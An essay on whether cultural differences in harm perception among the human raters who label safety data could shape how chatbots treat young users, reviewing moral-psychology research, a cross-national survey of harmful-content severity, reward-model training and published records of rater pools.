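# Cultural differences in harm perception and the raters who label safety data for young people's chatbots

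## The question and the terms it needs

Companies train and test chatbots partly on human raters' judgements of which replies are safe. Developers rarely say which countries the raters live in, while the chatbots' users, many of them under 18, live almost everywhere. Psychologists have found that people in different societies sometimes disagree about what is harmful. If most raters come from one region, a chatbot may learn that region's sense of harm and apply it to children elsewhere. This concern is plausible, but it depends on more assumptions than are obvious at first.

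Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her father went through her phone, that he has forbidden her to see a friend, and that nobody at home has spoken to her since. The chatbot replies that this sounds painful and asks whether she would like to say more. The company that runs the chatbot asks people in two countries whether the reply is safe. In the first country, most say it is, because the girl is upset and a kind question may bring out something an adult ought to know. In the second, most call it unsafe, because they think the chatbot is coaxing a child to discuss family matters with outsiders and fails to mention the aunt or grandmother who would normally step in.

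### The WEIRD critique

The psychological side of the question goes back to a review article, *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010). It argued that behavioural scientists routinely make claims about people in general after studying only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A sample of participants from such societies is called a WEIRD sample. As evidence of how narrow the samples are, the article cites the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's analysis of the top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. About 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone.

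Narrow samples are more misleading when results vary between populations. The article's main claim is that results often do vary, and that WEIRD samples tend to fall at the extreme end of the range.

One of its examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and many viewers see one line as longer. In the 1960s a team of anthropologists and psychologists varied the lengths of the lines to find when people in 16 societies judged them equal. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The team suspected that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings trains people to see the illusion. Children between 5 and 11 already differed from one society to the next, so findings about children in one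 country cannot be assumed to apply to children in general.

Fairness is another example. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of real money and a second player accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing if the offer is refused. Players in industrialised countries, most of them students, typically offer 40 to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. Some theorists attributed this to an evolved human sense of fairness. Researchers then ran the game and related ones in 23 small-scale societies. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and their partners accepted them. In almost half of the societies in the later round of this research, people also became more willing to refuse offers as they grew too generous, which undergraduates do not do.

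Henrich and colleagues expected a full accounting to find a great many similarities among human minds, and they took no position on whether the differences they found came from culture, environment or genes. Their critique is a reason to test a generalisation before relying on it, but it can't be used to predict how much two particular countries will differ over a particular chatbot reply to a 14-year-old.

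It is also unclear what such experiments measure. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the complaint about sampling but warned that players of economic games may differ because they interpret the situation differently, not necessarily because of deep psychological differences. The same warning applies to chatbot safety ratings. Raters in the second country may hold a different view of what hurts a child, or they may have taken "safe" to mean "a reply her parents would accept" where the others took it to mean "a reply that does not endanger her". The data would look the same either way. A clearer instruction might remove the disagreement if the raters had understood "safe" differently, but would only hide it if they held different views of harm.

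### What a rater does

A rater is a person whom a company pays or asks to judge a chatbot's output, and a dataset's rater pool is everyone whose judgements go into it. The largest developers still use raters. A system card is the report on testing that comes out with a model. In its 2026 system card for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). It engages them through outside platforms.

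*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the buyer of the data and the firm that supplies it agree on instructions before rating starts. These instructions are intricate and cover many corner cases and priorities. The rating guideline is the part that defines what counts as unsafe. The rater then reads a prompt or a whole conversation, together with one or more responses, and records a judgement.

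A rater's judgement can be recorded as a safety label or as preference data. A safety label is a verdict that a prompt or response is safe or unsafe, or a score on a scale between the two. Preference data are records of which of two responses a rater chose, often by marking a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale to prevent ties, but then, as Lambert notes, kept only which response won when they trained the model.

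The two records contain different information. A chosen response only has to be better than the alternative on the screen. Suppose a rater compares the warm reply with a curt one that tells the girl to obey her father. A rater who dislikes both must still pick one. If the rater picks the warm reply, the preference data will show that it won, but not that the rater would have kept it from a child altogether. A safety label on each reply would have recorded that objection. Developers can also turn scores into preferences by pairing the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

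### How a reward model learns from the choices

Raters cannot judge every reply a chatbot might give, so developers train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small added component that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. The number is meant to be higher for responses that raters would choose.

The standard way to train one uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the probability of a rater choosing response A over response B is

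P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's lead grows. For each recorded choice, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected response higher. It then adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty.

Numbers for the invented case show what this does. Suppose raters in the first country choose the warm reply over the curt one 80% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices exactly puts the warm reply ahead by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the raters in the second country choose it only 30% of the time, a model that fits their choices puts it behind by about 0.85. The replies have not changed, and neither has the method, but the sign of the difference has. (What happens when a company mixes both groups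 into one pool is a matter of arithmetic that comes up later, with the research on training.)

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a reward model trained only on comparisons has no fixed score above which a reply is safe.

In the last stage, the chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training procedure makes responses with high scores more likely. Anything that influenced the raters' judgments can therefore influence the chatbot, including things nobody asked them to consider. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward as representing whatever aspects of a response the rater was using, on the kinds of prompt in the data. The raters' comparisons do not determine what the score should be for other kinds of prompt. If few comparisons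 involved a child quarrelling with her parents, the reward model still scores the girl's conversation, but it does so by extrapolating from conversations that may have little to do with hers.

### Guidelines and AI judges

A rating guideline can reduce the influence of a rater's own culture on the label. If it states that any reply asking a minor for details of a family conflict is unsafe, raters in both countries can apply it and agree. Whoever wrote that rule has then made the cultural choice for them. How far this happens in practice is uncertain. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether professional raters who are told to follow a set of preferences follow those instructions or their own values.

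Guidelines also direct AI judges, which are language models that score responses in place of human raters. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model receives a prompt, two responses and one or more written principles, and picks the response that better fits the principles. Its picks become preference data, and training uses them as it would use human choices. A newer variant gives the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one particular prompt, often by a language model.

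As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias, where bias means error that leans the same way each time. That bias makes AI feedback awkward for questions about culture. When raters from several countries disagree, developers can find the disagreement in their split votes, but an AI judge that leans towards one region's view may give the same verdict every time. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) point out that automated methods of this kind assume that models can reliably simulate diverse human perspectives, an assumption they call unsubstantiated.

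Human raters also matter for testing. AI judges can score a model's answers cheaply, but people still create the benchmarks and reference labels that the scores depend on. A narrow pool of raters could therefore both shape a chatbot and set the standard its developer later uses to judge it safe.

### Harm that people perceive and harm that happens

Harm perception is a person's judgement of whether something is harmful, and how harmful it is. A safety label records that judgement, not the harm itself. The warm reply's effect on the girl depends on whether she feels less alone, whether she tells the chatbot about something dangerous, and whether her father reads the conversation the next morning and what he does then. Both groups of raters could be wrong about her, and they are adults judging on behalf of a child they have never met.

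Research on raters often moves from perceived harm to actual harm without much comment. Saakyan and colleagues describe safety ratings as perceptions, then reason that a model trained on geographically uniform data risks producing harmful outputs for the populations the data left out. For some content, perception is good evidence of harm. An insult does much of its damage by being perceived as one, so people from the group it targets are well placed to judge the harm. Perception is weaker evidence when the content is advice to a child in a family conflict. A rater from the girl's country may know better how fathers there react when a daughter confides in them, and that knowledge is useful, but the rater is still predicting what will happen in her home and could be wrong.

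### The six links

A youth-facing chatbot is one that a company offers to people under 18, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Teens, or knows they use. For the WEIRD critique to show that such a chatbot serves some young people badly because of who rated its replies, all of the following must be true.

1. Harm perception differs between populations. People in different countries disagree about whether the same thing is harmful, or about how harmful it is, by more than people within one country do by chance.
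2. Rater pools are narrow. Most of the raters behind a dataset come from one region. It need not be a Western one, since a company that hired nearly all its raters in a single low-wage country would have a narrow pool too.
3. A rater's culture changes the labels. The difference has to appear in the verdicts people give at work, with a guideline in front of them, and not only in their answers to a psychologist.
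4. It does so for content concerning minors. Adults might agree more readily when the user is a child. They might also agree less, since families differ over how much authority a parent has.
5. The change survives training. Pooling, guidelines and AI judges all stand between a rater's verdict and the chatbot's reply, and any of them could wash the difference out or enlarge it.
6. The resulting behaviour is worse for young users elsewhere. A reply can be foreign to a child's surroundings and still do her good, so this needs evidence about the children, and some standard of what "worse" means.

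Each of the six links needs its own evidence, and the inference fails if any link does. An experiment on moral judgement among students bears only on the first link, and a company's staffing records bear only on the second. If raters followed their guidelines so closely that their nationality had no effect on the labels, hiring in twenty more countries would not change the reply to the girl, even if the differences psychologists have measured are real.

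Even if the chain is broken, chatbots may still treat young people worse in some countries than in others for other reasons. According to Anthropic's system card, the quality of its models' output varies by language, so a girl who writes in a language the model handles poorly may get a clumsy answer no matter who rated the training data. A bad reply in one country is therefore weak evidence about the rater pool until someone has ruled out language as the cause.

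## Psychology experiments and surveys on what people count as harmful

Psychologists have been arguing since the 1980s about the first of the six links, whether people in different places disagree about harm. They have good evidence of disagreement, but much of it is between social classes or political camps within one country. In one of the best-known experiments, people who disagreed sharply about whether an act was wrong mostly agreed about whether it hurt anyone.

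### Offensive acts without a victim

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked whether people condemn acts they consider harmless. They wrote stories meant to offend without hurting anybody. In one, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. For comparison, everyone heard about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats with his hands.

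The team interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the richer south. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of higher social status, and the same numbers of lower status. The adults were 19 to 26 years old and the children 10 to 12. All the higher-status adults were university students. In Philadelphia, interviewers approached them on a campus walkway and the lower-status adults outside a McDonald's in the poor neighbourhood around the university.

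After each story, the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the actor. Finally, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do the same thing and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right. Haidt and colleagues took it as a sign of moral judgement when a participant said that someone should stop or punish the actor, or that one of the countries had a bad custom. The table shows the average percentage of offensive stories that drew each of these answers in each group.

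| Group | Stop or punish, lower status | Stop or punish, higher status | Bad custom anywhere, lower status | Bad custom anywhere, higher status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, Recife | 63 | 35 | 70 | 26 |
| Adults, Porto Alegre | 57 | 34 | 64 | 29 |
| Adults, Philadelphia | 63 | 19 | 63 | 14 |
| Children, Recife | 97 | 85 | 93 | 82 |
| Children, Porto Alegre | 58 | 42 | 86 | 58 |
| Children, Philadelphia | 69 | 34 | 72 | 25 |

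Among adults, class mattered far more than country, which is also how Haidt later summarised the study. With every group weighted equally, lower-status adults wanted interference in 61% of cases and students in 29%, a gap of 32 points. The gap between Brazilians and Philadelphians was 6 points. In Philadelphia, 80% of lower-status adults wanted the family in the dog story stopped or punished, compared with 10% of students.

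That summary fits the adults better than the children. Among children, the gap for interference was 21 points between classes and 19 between countries, and the gaps for the question about customs were 29 and 31. The national figure for interference is also misleading, because the biggest difference was within Brazil. Children in Recife wanted interference in 91% of cases, while those in Porto Alegre wanted it in roughly half, about as often as those in Philadelphia.

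In pilot interviews many children condemned everything, and the researchers suspected that they were trying to look good. To counter this, the researchers told every child beforehand that some foreign customs are fine, and added a story about a girl who goes for a walk dressed in blue. They replaced the children who found fault with her, six in Recife, two in Philadelphia and none in Porto Alegre. Some of the Recife children's strictness may therefore have been politeness towards the interviewer. The Philadelphia school board refused to let public school pupils hear the kissing story, so those pupils heard one about a boy who makes himself vomit in order to eat more candy. The class and city effects remained when the researchers left out both stories.

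Class also combines several factors. In Philadelphia, all the higher-status participants were white and all the lower-status participants were Black, and the two groups differed in religion and schooling too. Race alone cannot explain the class gap, because the gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were white. However, the study cannot separate the effects of schooling from those of income.

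Adults' answers about harm, unlike their answers about punishment, did not differ significantly by city or class. Adults mentioned a possible victim in 38% of the offensive stories, usually the actor, who might feel guilty or fall ill. They named somebody else in only 13% of cases. The class difference in wanting interference remained when the researchers kept only the cases in which a participant had called the act harmless and said that seeing it would bother them.

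Haidt and colleagues also checked how often people's answers about harm and about being bothered matched their judgement of whether a custom is bad everywhere. In the four mostly permissive groups (the three groups of students and the private-school children of Philadelphia), the answer about harm matched the judgement in 66% of cases and the answer about being bothered in 55%. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, the figures were 56% for harm and 70% for being bothered. Similarly, two raters who label the same chatbot reply "unsafe" could mean different things, one that the reply will hurt the user and the other that nobody should say such a thing to a child.

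### The argument over harm

The experiment was part of an older dispute. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test to distinguish moral judgements from conventional ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, an interviewer describes a misdeed to a child and asks whether it would still be wrong in another place, or if someone in authority allowed it. Most children can make the distinction by age four. They say that hitting is wrong everywhere, even if a teacher allows it, but that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only where a rule forbids it. When asked why, they cite the victim for hitting, and social expectations or punishment for pyjamas. Turiel concluded that morality is about harm, injustice and rights.

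The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this described Americans better than it described people in general. *Culture and moral development*, his 1987 study with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, compared families in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar with families in a university neighbourhood of Chicago. The Indian participants treated rules about food, clothing and the roles of the sexes as binding on everyone, while the Americans considered some of these practices local convention. Shweder later proposed that people moralise in three codes. The ethics of autonomy deals with harm, rights and justice; the ethics of community deals with duty, respect and obedience within a role; and the ethics of divinity deals with purity and degradation. Every society can use all three, but some rely heavily on one.

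The justifications Haidt and colleagues recorded partly fit this scheme. Students in Philadelphia appealed to harm, rights or freedom of choice in 59% of their explanations, while lower-status adults in the same city did so in 16% and talked more about duty and respect. The ethics of divinity barely appeared except in explanations about the chicken story.

In response to the Indian findings, Turiel and two colleagues argued that moral disagreement between societies is often disagreement about facts, and that people who shared the same beliefs about the world would condemn roughly the same acts. One of Shweder's examples was a widow who eats fish. Americans thought the ban on this was an arbitrary custom, but people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish excites a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her desires and offend her husband's spirit. Both groups might agree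 that a wife should not wrong her husband, but disagree about the effects of eating fish.

Haidt and colleagues had this reply in mind when they asked each participant about harm. The adults differed little in the harm they saw, so factual beliefs about victims cannot explain why some wanted to punish the family that ate its dog. This is a fair point against Turiel for these stories, but the researchers chose them because the harm was hard to find. Factual beliefs may still play a large part when people judge advice to a teenager, because that judgment depends almost entirely on what they expect to happen next.

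*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) returns to harm as the basis of moral judgement. It opens with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." The verb is invented, yet readers immediately judge that the man did something immoral. Schein and Gray argue that people compare acts to a mental template of an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, and that they perceive this pattern quickly, as a matter of degree, and without reasoning it out. They attribute cultural disagreements to differences in the agents, victims and kinds of damage people see, including damage to a soul. In their view, only the experimenters considered the "harmless" wrongs in earlier experiments harmless.

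The last charge is a little unfair to Haidt and colleagues, who did ask people whether they saw harm. Schein and Gray's better objection is that an unhurried interview gives people time to reason away the harm they first sensed. They hold that judging something harmless takes effort.

*Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, by Schein, Ritter and Gray, reports three studies in which perceived harm statistically accounted for much of the link between finding an act disgusting and calling it immoral. In many of their analyses, the link disappeared once they controlled for harm. The same pattern could appear if people condemn an act first and then look for a victim, as Haidt and colleagues suspected they do. One child in Haidt's study, clearly sure that a woman had done wrong by cutting up a flag for rags, hesitantly suggested that the rags might block the drain. Schein and Gray accept that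 judging an act wrong also makes people see harm in it, and they describe a loop in which each judgement reinforces the other. A correlation between the two therefore can't show which came first.

The two sides now agree on more than their language suggests. Gray and Pratt (2024) say in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* that moral judgements differ across cultures, and that perceptions of harm are built from universal elements such as intention, causation and suffering but depend on cultural context. Shweder could accept most of that and still object to calling spiritual pollution a harm. The choice of word still matters to a chatbot company, because its rating guideline will probably use the word "harm", and whoever writes it will probably not be thinking of damage to the soul.

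### What each account predicts for a rater

Consider again the 14-year-old whose father went through her phone, and a rater who calls the chatbot's warm reply unsafe.

If Shweder is right, the rater may not expect the girl to be harmed. She objects because, in her view, a daughter owes her family discretion and the chatbot has encouraged the girl to ignore that duty. A guideline to flag only replies likely to injure the user should then change the rater's verdict, or at least make her hesitate.

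If Turiel is right, the rater expects the conversation to have harmful consequences. Perhaps she believes that a father who finds it will punish his daughter, or that an aunt would have settled the quarrel within days. A narrower definition of "unsafe" would have little effect on her label, since she is already thinking of injury, but good information about what usually happens to girls who confide in a chatbot might change it.

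On Schein and Gray's account, the rater sees harm at once and could name a victim if asked, though the victim might be the family. Telling her to look for harm would not change her verdict, and might even make her more certain of it. Their theory also suggests that she would flag more replies when she has to work fast, because reconsidering a reply and deciding it is harmless takes time. Raters often have quotas, so it would be useful to know whether this happens.

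A company could test all three accounts with one set of conversations by varying the guideline, the background information and the time raters are given. The accounts are compatible, and the same rater might fit Turiel's on family quarrels and Shweder's on swearing.

An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, observes that people who want to argue that an act is wrong point to the harm it does, often to children. A rater who merely dislikes a chatbot's reply to a 14-year-old can therefore justify flagging it by citing harm to a child. An instruction to flag "anything harmful to minors" may not keep such disapproval out of the labels.

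### Questionnaires about moral values

Interviewing people in many countries is slow, so researchers often use questionnaires. Moral foundations theory, which Haidt later developed with others, sorts moral concerns into several kinds, and people who take its questionnaire rate how much they agree with statements about these concerns. Atari and colleagues published a revised version in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). Their first pool of statements about care included "It bothers me to see someone get hurt" and "I try very hard not to hurt anyone's feelings."

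The revised questionnaire measures six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The older version grouped equality and proportionality under fairness. The team used data from 25 populations, including 3,902 people in 19 of them for the main comparison, and found that the six-part structure held up reasonably well across these populations. The connections between the concerns varied, and those central to the network in one population could be peripheral in another.

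This supports the idea of several moral codes, but some psychologists doubt that all six are real categories. *Problem of Purity* argues that researchers have defined purity mainly by the absence of obvious harm to another person. It argues that purity is better understood as a loose set of themes in moral talk, based on each culture's ideas of harm.

A more basic limit on using the questionnaire to predict labels is that it records what people value in general. Two raters who both care strongly about authority may disagree about whether a reply that asks a girl how she feels undermines her father's authority. To test whether the scores predict labels, researchers have to give raters the questionnaire and compare their scores with their labels, as the next group of experiments did for offensive language.

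### Perceived risk

Other researchers study how dangerous people think things are. From the late 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues developed the psychometric method. Participants rate the overall risk of many hazards, such as nuclear power, bicycles and food colouring. They also rate each hazard on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether its effects are immediate, how well scientists understand it, and how many people it could kill at once. The researchers average the ratings and use factor analysis to find groups of qualities that rise and fall together.

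Slovic called one of the two recurring groups "dread", which covers hazards that people find uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them. The other, "unknown" risk, covers hazards that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. The dread score in particular predicts how risky ordinary people think something is, often better than the annual number of deaths does. A chatbot that talks to children in private might therefore worry people more than its record justifies, or before it has a record.

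Englander, Farago, Slovic and Fischhoff used the method in 1986 to compare Hungarian and American respondents. The Hungarians rated 84 of 90 hazards as less risky than the Americans did. The two groups also ranked the hazards differently, with Hungarians relatively more worried about everyday dangers such as railways and home appliances, and Americans about radiation and chemicals.

If raters in one country saw less risk in everything but ranked replies by risk in the same order as other raters, they would label fewer replies "unsafe", but their preference data could look the same. If they ranked the replies in a different order, both their labels and their preference data would differ.

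The Hungarian comparison is forty years old, and its results may partly reflect how people in each country use a rating scale. A Hungarian who answers "30" could be as afraid as an American who answers "50".

### Harmful posts in eight countries

The survey closest to a rater's work asked about social media. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 adult Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, a little over 200 in each country. It covered 66 types of content that platforms prohibit, from clickbait to terrorism. Each participant rated a random 33 types, presented as short scenarios, so each type received about 100 ratings per country. Facebook's research arm paid for the work but had no role in the analysis.

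The researchers measured severity by asking participants how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Participants could enter any number, including zero. The researchers capped the most extreme answers, rescaled each person's answers to a common range, and averaged the two measures. The rescaling made different currencies comparable but removed any overall difference in strictness, so the survey can show how Egyptians rank different kinds of content, but not whether they are stricter than Brazilians.

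Differences between types of content were also larger on an open scale than on a closed one. On an ordinary five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, American participants scored child exploitation imagery less than twice as high as engagement abuse (clickbait and similar tricks). When they could name any sum, the figure for child exploitation imagery was almost fifteen times as high. Safety labels on a short scale may likewise understate how much worse the worst content is.

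No two countries produced the same ranking, but all the rankings were positively correlated, with correlations between pairs of countries ranging from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. The American ranking correlated more strongly with the Brazilian (about 0.88) than with the Vietnamese (0.65). Jiang and colleagues sorted the countries into five clusters: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Vietnam with Indonesia, and Egypt and Turkey each in a cluster of their own.

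These clusters are weak. The best arrangement scored only 0.13 on the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and well separated. The Philippines correlated more strongly with the United States (0.84), which is in a different cluster, than Vietnam did with Indonesia (0.81), which is in the same one. A company that divided its raters into regional blocs on this evidence would be relying too heavily on the cluster boundaries. Brazil was also grouped with the United States, which doesn't fit a simple division between Western and non-Western countries.

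#### Content involving minors

The researchers grouped the 66 types of content into nine topics, one of which, "vulnerable groups", covered child exploitation, child abuse and similar material. This topic had the most severe median rank overall and in six of the eight countries. Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism, ranked higher in Egypt, and financial harm ranked higher in Vietnam. In every country, at least one of the topic's types was among the six ranked most severe.

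People may all rank the exploitation of children near the top and still disagree about which pictures or remarks count as sexualising a child. Of the 66 types, "minor sexualization" and depictions of self-injury had the largest gap between the highest and lowest country rankings, at 45 places each. The gap for violent images of child abuse was 35 places. Participants in Vietnam and Indonesia ranked both child nudity and the sexualisation of minors as less severe than the other clusters did.

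A company with teenage users would worry about several of the other disputed types. Rankings differed by 38 places for the promotion of eating disorders and by 34 for the depiction of suicide. Turkish participants ranked eating-disorder content as more severe than the others did, and the depiction of suicide as less severe. Participants in India and the Philippines ranked the promotion of suicide lower than other participants did.

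In every country, severity rose roughly exponentially with rank, at a rate the researchers estimated. On the American curve, each step up the ranking adds about 3% to severity, so a gap of 45 places multiplies it by about 3.7. On the flatter Indian curve, the same gap only doubles it. These differences are real but smaller than they look from the ranks. Each figure is based on about 100 ratings, so some of the movement in the crowded middle of the ranking must be chance.

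The countries agreed most at the top and bottom of the ranking. Clickbait came last or second to last in all eight. This agreement is partly arithmetic, because a type of content can have an average rank near first or last only if nearly every country puts it there. Still, if the eight publics had nothing in common, no type would have had an average rank near either end.

Jiang and colleagues did not explain the national differences and warned against inventing cultural explanations. They also pointed out that the categories came from American platforms, so the survey could not capture harms that people elsewhere recognise but American policy does not name. The participants were over 18 and judged strangers' posts, so their rankings may not apply to a chatbot's replies to a child.

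The same team's interviews help explain such a ranking. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 52 people, 40 of them professionals in fields such as content moderation and mental health. It distinguishes physical, emotional, relational and financial harm, and finds that severity also depends on factors such as intent, scale and the victim's vulnerability. Two raters could agree that the warm reply eases the girl's distress but strains her relationship with her father, and disagree only about which matters more.

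### How far the critique reaches

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) gives a reason to doubt that psychology varies between countries as much as these studies might suggest. It repeated 28 published experiments with about 15,000 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the original findings held up. Effects that failed tended to fail everywhere, and those that held up mostly did so at similar strength. The team scored the countries for how WEIRD they were and found little difference between the more and less WEIRD samples. In one of the repeated studies, which used trolley problems, participants again found it far more acceptable to divert a trolley, killing one person, than to push someone in front of it.

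*Many Labs 2* is strong evidence against the idea that every psychological finding from a WEIRD sample fails to hold in other countries, but it is weaker evidence about safety labels. It mostly compared how much a change in the materials altered people's responses. People in two countries can respond equally to a change while starting from very different levels, and a safety label records the level of harm a rater sees. Many of the samples were also university students, and Haidt and colleagues had warned that research on students would exaggerate how alike people are. In their own data, students in the three cities resembled one another more than they resembled their poorer neighbours.

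Variation within countries also poses a problem for the critique. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb, who works in Turiel's tradition, argues that researchers who contrast individualistic with collectivistic societies overlook how much people in any society disagree and resist its norms. She cites a 2002 meta-analysis that found the differences between the two kinds of society were neither large nor systematic. She also argues that people live differently under the same customs depending on how much power they have, and she reviews research in which American adolescents increasingly reject their parents' authority over their appearance, rooms and curfews. A rater from the girl's own country might see the quarrel over the phone as she does or as her father does, and no one could tell which from nationality alone.

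Political disagreement within the United States has a similar structure. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* traces it, across twelve studies, to different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Liberals tend to see some groups as vulnerable and others as their oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and evenly spread. If that is right, raters who are all American could still disagree about whom a chatbot might hurt.

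Research on children has a worse sampling problem than research on adults. In *The persistent sampling bias in developmental psychology*, Nielsen and colleagues (2017) found that more than nine in ten participants in articles from leading child-development journals between 2006 and 2010 came from WEIRD societies, and they saw little sign of improvement. This bias can affect rating guidelines, because a company that asks experts what upsets or helps a 13-year-old will get answers based mostly on studies of Western 13-year-olds. Research on cultural norms and physical discipline suggests that the same parental act can mean different things in different places, so a rule that is accurate for one group of children may be wrong for another.

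### Predictions that someone could test on raters

The survey of harmful posts leads to the most specific prediction. Raters from different countries should agree that child exploitation material is unsafe and that clickbait is a minor problem, and should disagree most about content in between, including depictions of self-injury and the promotion of eating disorders. To test this, a company would need several raters in each country to label the same items, so that it could compare disagreement between countries with disagreement within them. If disagreement between countries were no larger, the rankings of Facebook posts would be of little use for predicting how raters label data.

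Haidt and colleagues' results suggest recruiting raters with different levels of schooling as well as from different countries. A firm that hires English-speaking graduates in ten countries may find that they label much alike, and conclude that culture hardly matters. It might find a wide gap within just one of those countries if it also hired people who had left school early. The study also implies that raters would differ less when asked whether a reply would hurt the user than when asked whether it is acceptable. Schein and Gray would expect the wording to make much less difference.

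The comparison of Hungarian and American risk ratings supports a weaker prediction, that raters from different countries will differ more in how many replies they call unsafe than in which of two replies they prefer. We cannot predict from the values questionnaire or *Many Labs 2* which replies raters will flag, but *Many Labs 2* is a good reason to expect that some national differences will be small.

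These findings don't justify predicting that Western raters will be more lenient than others. When asked about the family that ate its dog, lower-status adults in Philadelphia called for interference more often than any group of adults in Brazil.

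## Records of who labels safety data for chatbots that minors use

In one of the best-documented early cases, many of the people who rated chatbot replies were not Westerners. It is unclear whether most raters for the chatbots that teenagers use today are Westerners, because OpenAI has published too little about its raters and reporters have found out too little about Google's and Meta's.

### Two early rater pools

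OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. About 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. These percentages represent only three or four people each, and the contractors who did not answer may have been different.

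Nationality also doesn't reliably indicate where the raters lived. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, which leaves it unclear where the Bangladeshi raters lived. Nearly nine in ten of the raters who answered had a degree, which may matter more than their nationality, given the class gap that Haidt and colleagues found. The published results do not show how many raters had children.

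For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. To produce the harmlessness data, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked which of two replies was more harmful. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

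OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, wrote instructions for their raters and answered their questions about difficult cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this trained the model towards their own preferences as well as the raters'. An American view of harm could enter Anthropic's data through the raters and OpenAI's data through the instructions.

Instructions never cover everything, though. Raters in Manila who follow rules written in San Francisco must use their own judgement on cases the rule writers didn't anticipate, and a quarrel over a daughter's phone could well be one.

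Neither company was building a product for minors, and both have since changed their methods. The two pools show how much projects from the same year could differ, but they are not a guide to who rates replies in 2026.

### Where current raters live

The clearest recent evidence of a rater pool concentrated in one country concerns Google. Thousands of contractors evaluate, edit and rewrite replies from its chatbot, Gemini. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that most raters at one outsourcing firm, GlobalLogic, are in the United States and work on English-language content.

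GlobalLogic is only one of Google's suppliers. According to The Nation (2025), the number of contractors working for Google is not public, but one person who works with GlobalLogic's raters estimates that there may be as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten firms. Other firms may employ people elsewhere to rate replies in other languages, or Google may collect few such ratings and rely on the English ones to carry over. In the second case, the replies a teenager in Jakarta gets in Indonesian would depend mostly on ratings of English replies.

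Press reports may also make the pool look more American than it is. In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation into Google's raters, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reposted on his website in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The investigation opens with Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas. The Nation quotes her too, on American labour law. GlobalLogic's raters were campaigning for better pay and job security, and reporters who write in English can find workers in an American labour dispute more easily than a contractor in Dhaka who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

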